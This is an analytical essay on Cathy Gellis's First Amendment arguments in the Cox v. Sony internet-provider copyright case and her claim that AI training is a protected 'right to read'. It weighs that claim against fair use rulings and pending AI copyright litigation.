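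A reader objected under her Techdirt post that *Vullo* concerned protected speech, and piracy is not protected. In an unsigned reply that began "We addressed this," someone asked how anyone could know which speech was protected before a court had considered it. The reader then pointed out that *Bantam Books* did not rule out restraints under close judicial supervision. A law that allowed disconnection only after a quick court hearing might therefore be constitutional, and it would address much of Gellis's complaint.

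*Cox* also differed from *Vullo* because its plaintiffs were private companies, and the First Amendment restrains only the government. Gellis treats the liability law as government pressure but doesn't separately defend that step. She could have cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a private libel suit because a court that awards damages is exercising the state's power. By the same reasoning, a billion-dollar copyright judgment is government action.

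That does not make every disconnection unconstitutional. Cox is a private company, so a customer who sued it for violating the First Amendment would probably lose. Gellis has to show that the threat of damages drives Cox's decision, and the size of this verdict makes that plausible. She would also have to show that the liability rule itself goes too far, since courts routinely award damages for libel and copyright infringement. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court said that copyright's own limits, including fair use, ordinarily protect free speech well enough. But a customer whom Cox disconnects based on an accusation never gets to argue fair use before a judge.

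Gellis also says, based on *Moody*, that the threat of liability violates Cox's own right to decide whom and what to carry. That argument fits Facebook's feed much better than Cox's network, because Cox carries its customers' traffic without selecting or arranging it and so has little editorial judgment to protect.

### Her fear that the model will spread

The second half of the brief is about everyone else who carries or hosts speech. Gellis argues that if courts accept this kind of liability for copyright, no principle would stop legislatures from using it for anything else they dislike. She points to a proposal to make platforms moderate health information as officials prefer, and to fears that Donald Trump would use a law against nonconsensual intimate images to remove political speech. Some people already disguise other complaints as copyright claims, and she cites reporting on Eliminalia,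 which helped powerful clients clean up their online pasts.

Those examples show that the temptation exists, but courts had other ways to limit liability. Section 230 blocks most claims outside intellectual property, and in *Twitter v. Taamneh* the Supreme Court held that providing ordinary service to wrongdoers isn't enough for liability. Gellis answers that Congress could repeal Section 230 and that only the Constitution offers lasting protection.

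However, she proposes a very broad rule, asking the Court to treat holding platforms responsible for their users' activity as "inherently suspect" in every kind of case. That would cast doubt on *MGM v. Grokster*, the 2005 decision that held a file-sharing company liable after it had tried to attract people looking for pirated music. Her argument is more convincing for a provider that sells everyone the same connection than for a company that deliberately promotes infringement, because the latter has done something wrong itself.

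### The record companies' case

The labels believed Cox knew which accounts were the problem and kept them anyway. In a June 2025 filing, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Labels push back against government support for Cox Communications in copyright infringement*, they said it "took no meaningful steps to stop infringement" and continued to serve "specific, identifiable subscribers." The Fourth Circuit had agreed that jurors could conclude from the evidence that Cox expected the infringement to continue and kept the customers for their money. That was easier to believe because Cox had disconnected 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

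A law professor supplied the legal theory in Boyden (2025), *Brief of Amicus Curiae Prof. Bruce E. Boyden in Support of Respondents*. Copyright infringement is a kind of tort, a civil wrong, and tort law holds people liable if they knowingly give substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing, even if they don't want it to succeed. In an 1886 case, a court applied a similar rule to the seller of a printing plate who knew the buyer would use it to infringe.

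Boyden thought a company that sells a widely useful service and knows little about particular wrongs should not normally be liable. It could become liable if it learned of a particular customer's wrongdoing and kept helping that customer. Boyden also accepted that a notice should not prove knowledge without other signs that it was reliable, but thought the jury had seen enough such signs.

This is a reasonable view of fault, and it addresses some of Gellis's concern about false accusations, though it does less for other people on a shared account. The US government sided with Cox on liability, arguing that a provider is not responsible for infringement just because it fails to disconnect customers after receiving notices.

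### The judgment of March 25, 2026

All nine justices ruled for Cox, ending the billion-dollar claim. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion for seven of them held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement." A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced people to infringe, as Grokster did, or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

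Cox had done neither. It had warned, suspended and sometimes disconnected customers, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Knowing that some customers would infringe was not enough to make Cox liable. The labels argued that the DMCA safe harbor would be pointless if providers had no duty to disconnect anyone, but Thomas answered that the safe harbor only gives providers defenses and does not create liability.

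Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not with the majority's rule. She would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, which the majority ruled out. She wrote that Cox would win even under that theory, because it could not know from a notice about a family's connection who had infringed. She warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence," since access providers would no longer have much reason to act against piracy.

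Ochoa also prefers Sotomayor's approach. The majority relied heavily on the 1984 *Sony* decision, which protected the maker of a video recorder. But a manufacturer has no further contact with a machine after selling it, while Cox supplies its service every month and can stop. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) argues that the majority reached the right result but mischaracterized precedent and mangled the ordinary meaning of "intent."

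Gellis got the result she wanted, but the Court decided the case by interpreting copyright law and did not rule on the First Amendment question. The justices shared her concern about people on shared connections, but they did not adopt her arguments from *Packingham* or *Vullo*. They also did not decide whether "repeat infringers" means people whom a court has found liable.

The difference matters because Congress can change copyright law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) lists ways it could, including redefining contributory infringement or making some DMCA conditions mandatory. If the Court had accepted Gellis's constitutional argument, Congress could not simply have restored the liability that Cox escaped.

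### After the ruling

Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision*, which closely follows Gellis's brief and is very likely her work, welcomed the judgment as a limit on platforms' liability. It argued that copyright could no longer serve as a model for expanding liability elsewhere. It acknowledged that Congress might still pass a law expanding liability, but that the law would have to overcome both *Cox* and *Vullo*. Of the two, only *Vullo* could be a constitutional obstacle, and the Court has yet to apply it to an ordinary liability law.

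The post also argued that platforms still need the DMCA and Section 230 because a lawsuit can ruin them even if they win. One reader replied that a judge can dismiss a case early anyway if the law imposes no liability. That is plausible for an access provider facing the claim that Cox defeated, but less reassuring for other services, against which plaintiffs can bring other claims.

The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, says the *Cox* decision applies only to internet providers that do not copy, distribute or host infringing material and do not control or encourage infringement. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue many kinds of technology companies. On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out a similar judgment against another internet provider, Grande, and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of *Cox*.

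Websites that host files remain more exposed to copyright claims. The Court did not change vicarious liability, so a copyright owner can still sue a service that profits directly from infringement it could control. Some hosts may also face claims of direct infringement. Neither claim requires proof of intent, so Ochoa expects hosts to keep following the DMCA's takedown rules.

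## What does she say about copyright and AI training?

Gellis thinks copyright law should not govern how companies train AI systems at all. Training means running software over a huge collection of text, images or other material, much of it under copyright, so that the software learns patterns from it. In 2023 the US Copyright Office asked the public how the law should treat this, including whether developers should need an owner's consent to train on a work (opting in) or whether owners should be able to object (opting out). Gellis answered no to both in *Comment of the Copia Institute*, which she filed on October 30 of that year.

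### The right to read

Her argument has five steps:

1. Copyright lets owners control the making and performing of works, but not the reading, watching or hearing of them. It exists so that there will be works for the public to enjoy, and a power to stop people reading would defeat that purpose.
2. The First Amendment also protects a right to receive information and ideas, which she calls the right to read.
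3. People may use tools to exercise that right. Nobody can listen to a record without a record player, and many blind people use screen readers, programs that speak text aloud.
4. Someone who may point a screen reader at one work may point it at many.
5. Training is software reading many works on behalf of the people developing it. They could read all those works themselves, so they may have software do it for them.

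She cites *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), about a school board that removed books from its libraries, for the second step. She cites *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), which struck down limits on indecent material online, for the third. The passage in *Pico* comes from an opinion that only some of the justices joined. Both cases were about the government restricting access to material, and neither involved copying, so they give little support to the fifth step.

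### Why fair use is only the minimum

Most defenders of AI training rely on fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. Gellis agrees that training should qualify "at minimum," but she doesn't want to rely on fair use alone, because it excuses something that would otherwise infringe. If training needs that excuse, then reading with a tool can be infringement, and an owner could forbid it in a case with different facts.

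The distinction also matters in practice because a fair use defense depends on the facts, so a developer may spend years in court finding out whether it has one. Gellis sees the same problem in weakening Section 230, although she doesn't mention cost in the comment.

In *Eldred*, the Supreme Court took the view that fair use ordinarily protects speech well enough. That view is an obstacle here too, and she doesn't discuss it in her comment.

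### The reply comment

Copia filed a second comment a little over a month later, replying to what others had told the Copyright Office. Techdirt's *The Copia Institute Tells The Copyright Office Again* summarizes its argument that people keep the right to read no matter how much or how fast they read. Copia argued that the law doesn't punish voracious readers, and that a record company can't stop anyone from playing an LP at the wrong speed.

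Copia also objected to the idea that a use is legitimate only if the copyright owner approves, or that it is wrong to make money from using a work for free. It argued that owners aren't entitled to all the money a work might produce. The Supreme Court took a similar position on parody in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), when it held that a rap group's commercial parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use.

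Some people worry that AI companies will train on works for free and then claim copyright in what their systems produce. Copia suggested that this output could go straight into the public domain, where anyone could use it. American law is already close to this. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that a work made entirely by a machine can't have a copyright, because the statute requires a human author. But the proposal deals with only part of the complaint, because AI companies make much of their money by selling access to their systems, which they can do whether or not anyone owns the output.

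The last point, about bias, was that copyright law offers no remedy if an employer's hiring AI discriminates. According to Techdirt, restricting the training data would make the bias worse. That is plausible when a group is missing from the data, but more of the same data won't help if that data records years of biased decisions. A hiring tool trained on a company's own personnel files also doesn't need anyone else's copyrighted work.

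### Training makes copies

The first step is the weak point because Gellis's description of copyright as control over "creation (or performance)" omits the right to reproduce the work in copies. That is the first right the copyright statute gives an owner, and it applies whatever the copy is for. Playing a record doesn't copy it, but an AI developer has to download the text, store it and feed it to the model.

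Even people who want AI companies to win accept that training involves copying. Matthew Sag, a law professor, has argued for more than a decade that copying for computer analysis is usually lawful. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, he writes that training "begins with several acts of literal copying." He adds that once the data is assembled, the training itself "is not copying in any conventional sense," which gives Gellis some support. In their suit against OpenAI, the Authors Guild (2026) and other plaintiffs argue that the company copied their books both when it downloaded them and when it trained on them.

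Her best reply is that all reading on a computer makes copies. Screen readers and web browsers must load a page into memory before they can speak or display it. If every such copy counted under copyright law, ordinary online reading would need a legal justification. Courts have partly addressed this concern. In 2008, the federal appeals court for New York held that a cable company did not make a copy, in the legal sense, when its equipment held bits of a television program for about a second. A training collection stored on a company's servers lasts much longer.

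The same court had already decided a case that is much worse for her, because it shows that copying in order to read can infringe. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a company scientist photocopied journal articles to file for later reference. His employer subscribed to the journal, and he was entitled to read every page. The court still held that the copying was not fair use, partly because publishers had a system for selling permission to photocopy.

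Gellis's own example of the Marrakesh Treaty also weakens her argument. The treaty helps people with visual impairments get books in formats they can use by requiring countries to create exceptions to copyright. Those exceptions were needed because copyright affects how people get access to works.

A reader of the second Techdirt post made Gellis's case better than the post did. The reader described three programs that scan a book: one reads it aloud, one counts how often each word appears, and the third is a language model that can identify the characters' names and hair color. The reader asked what makes only the third unlawful. This is a good question because the word counter also has to process the entire book. But the first two may also need a legal justification, and easily have one. When another reader compared AI models to compressed files, Masnick replied that they don't work that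 way, and that even if they did, search engines store full copies of web pages and courts have called that fair use. This fair use argument is a good defense of AI training, but Gellis considers it too modest.

Gellis assumes in her comment that developers could lawfully read everything they train on, and she doesn't address what should happen when they got books illegally. A right to read a novel lets you borrow or buy it, but doesn't entitle you to a free copy from a pirate site.

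### Is training really like reading?

AI companies have a stronger fair use case if training is unlike reading. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative," meaning that it has a different purpose from the original. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Meta's language models, wrote that a model's consumption of a book "is different than a person's" (quoted in Lee, 2025, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The difference helped Meta because taking statistical patterns from a novel serves a different purpose from the novel's own.

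The US Justice Department made a similar argument when it supported OpenAI's position on training in September 2026. It described training as different in kind from reading or republishing a work, according to *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein. Gellis can't easily use this reasoning, because her fifth step depends on training being a kind of reading.

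The department did use one comparison with human learning, which Sag recounts. As a teenager, the writer Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked. The *Kadrey* judge had remarked that competition from AI-written works could count against training. The government suggested that, on that logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published. Her typing is a good example of learning that copyright owners shouldn't be able to charge for. But she also made complete copies, so the example supports fair use better than it supports a rule that copyright never applies.

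### Licensing and market dilution

The Copyright Office did not accept Gellis's view. Its draft report of May 2025 treated training as a fair use question that depends on the facts, which means training may need a legal defense. According to Lowenstein's summary, some training is likely to be fair use, particularly for noncommercial research that doesn't let users reproduce the works. Copying from pirate sites to produce material that competes with the originals probably isn't fair use, especially when the developer could reasonably have bought a license.

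The Copyright Alliance made the licensing argument to the court in New York in October 2026. It said that robust markets for AI training licenses already exist, and cited deals such as The New York Times's with Amazon and Universal Music's with Stability AI, which makes image and music generators. The argument is that if some developers pay for licenses, those that don't are depriving copyright owners of income.

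Gellis's point that owners aren't entitled to every penny partly answers the argument that lost license fees count as harm. That argument is also somewhat circular, since the developer owes a fee only if the law already requires permission. Sag adds that licensing could never cover the whole internet, because finding and paying the owner of each page would cost more than the page is worth as training data. But *Texaco* counted lost fees when a working market existed, which fairly describes the market for newspaper archives and recorded music. The argument for counting them is much weaker for an old blog post.

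The other objection is market dilution, the theory that AI-generated books harm authors even if none of them copies anything, because there are so many that readers stop finding or buying the human ones. The Copyright Office endorsed this theory, and the judge in *Kadrey* suggested it. The Association of American Publishers told the New York court that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to a "flood of AI-generated books" (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

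Kang works with Authors Alliance, a group that supports fair use and calls this "ordinary competition." EFF gives the example of the author of the *Bridgerton* novels, who can't stop other people from publishing romances, whether or not AI helped to write them. Copyright protects what she wrote and leaves the genre open to everyone. Gellis insists on separating training from output, which leads to the same conclusion, and the law mostly supports her on this objection.

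It is less clear that policy supports her position. She says copyright exists so that people will have works to read. If cheap machine-made books drove enough writers out of business, there would be fewer human works, and putting the machine-made ones in the public domain would only make them cheaper.

Training and output also can't always be separated. Sag imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new Harry Potter stories closely reproducing the characters and plots. He thinks it would be artificial to ignore those stories when judging the copying that made them possible. Under Gellis's rule, J.K. Rowling could sue over the stories but never over the training. She would still have a remedy, but only after the stories appeared.

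### What the courts have decided

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. ROSS was a startup that built a search engine for lawyers. A user typed in a legal question, and the software found relevant passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy.

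To teach its AI what a good answer looked like, ROSS hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. Many of the questions came from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Thomson Reuters's editors. The trial judge compared the texts and found that the copying of 2,243 headnotes was so clear that no reasonable juror could deny it.

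The Third Circuit upheld that judgment on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case." ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to replace Westlaw. It did not dispute on appeal that the memo writers had copied them, so the court did not consider whether training falls outside copyright altogether.

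ROSS relied on fair use and lost, which shows why Gellis wants more than fair use. But under her rule, owners could never object to training, so a competitor could take the editors' work to build a substitute for it, and Thomson Reuters would have less reason to pay editors. She might reply that ROSS's contractors copied the headnotes into new documents before any software read them, which would make this ordinary copying by people. That distinction is fair, but she says in her comment that no owner should have any right to prevent the use of a work in training, and she makes no exception for how the developer prepares the data.

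Two trial judges in California have ruled more favorably for AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a general library from pirated copies was not. The case then settled. In *Kadrey*, Meta won on training because the authors had not developed the evidence for their best argument. The judge thought training would usually not be fair use, according to a July summary by Contreras (2026), a law professor. Sag points out that the discussion of dilution in *Kadrey* wasn't necessary to the result, so it isn't binding.

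*Bartz* comes closest to Gellis's way of thinking. The judge said it would be "unthinkable" to make people pay each time they drew on a book to write something new. But he said this while deciding fair use, and his ruling on the pirated library shows how much the copying still mattered.

The largest dispute is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by newspapers, authors and other publishers. Both sides asked him in September 2026 to decide the main issues without a trial, and OpenAI (2026) based its request on fair use. In its filing, the Justice Department urges him to accept that defense for training, but he doesn't have to follow its advice.

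By Kang's count, Stein approved 56 amicus briefs on November 6: 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. Engine Advocacy, Gellis's client in *Gonzalez*, supported OpenAI, as did EFF. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) doesn't list the Copia Institute among the supporters. The list is only a selection, so Copia may still have taken part, but no brief from it has come to light.

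Stein has already made one ruling related to opting out. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of their pages. Ziff Davis, a publisher, claimed that by ignoring these instructions, OpenAI had broken the DMCA's ban on getting around technical locks. The court dismissed that claim because, as Kang quotes the ruling, such instructions are "merely requests." Gellis would presumably approve, although Ziff Davis can still sue over the copying itself.

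### Her view of AI in general

Gellis made her broader remarks about AI in the same 2023 comment, mainly to explain why she thought the copyright debate had gone wrong. She called "artificial intelligence" a "meaningless buzzword" and said the technology was currently "just software, albeit sophisticated software," and not a ready replacement for human intellect. She thought people made it harder to ask what a given system did by talking about AI either as magic that could solve any problem or as a threat to human survival.

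She wrote that AI was capable of "both promise and peril" and could provoke genuine concerns as well as moral panics. Techdirt's *Wherein The Copia Institute Tells The Copyright Office There's No Place* repeats these points. She advised dealing with harmful uses directly, because stopping the training would also stop the useful things people might do with the same system.

The word "currently" matters because AI has advanced a great deal since October 2023. By late 2026 the best systems could do software work that takes a skilled person a day or more, and had proved famous mathematical conjectures. They are still software, so her description isn't wrong, but her comparison with a record player has become harder to defend as they have become better at producing work of their own.

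No later statement from her on AI in general has been found. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs* is a critique focused on fair use, but there is no good reason to attribute it to her. Her 2023 remarks are about copyright policy and don't show what she thinks about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.
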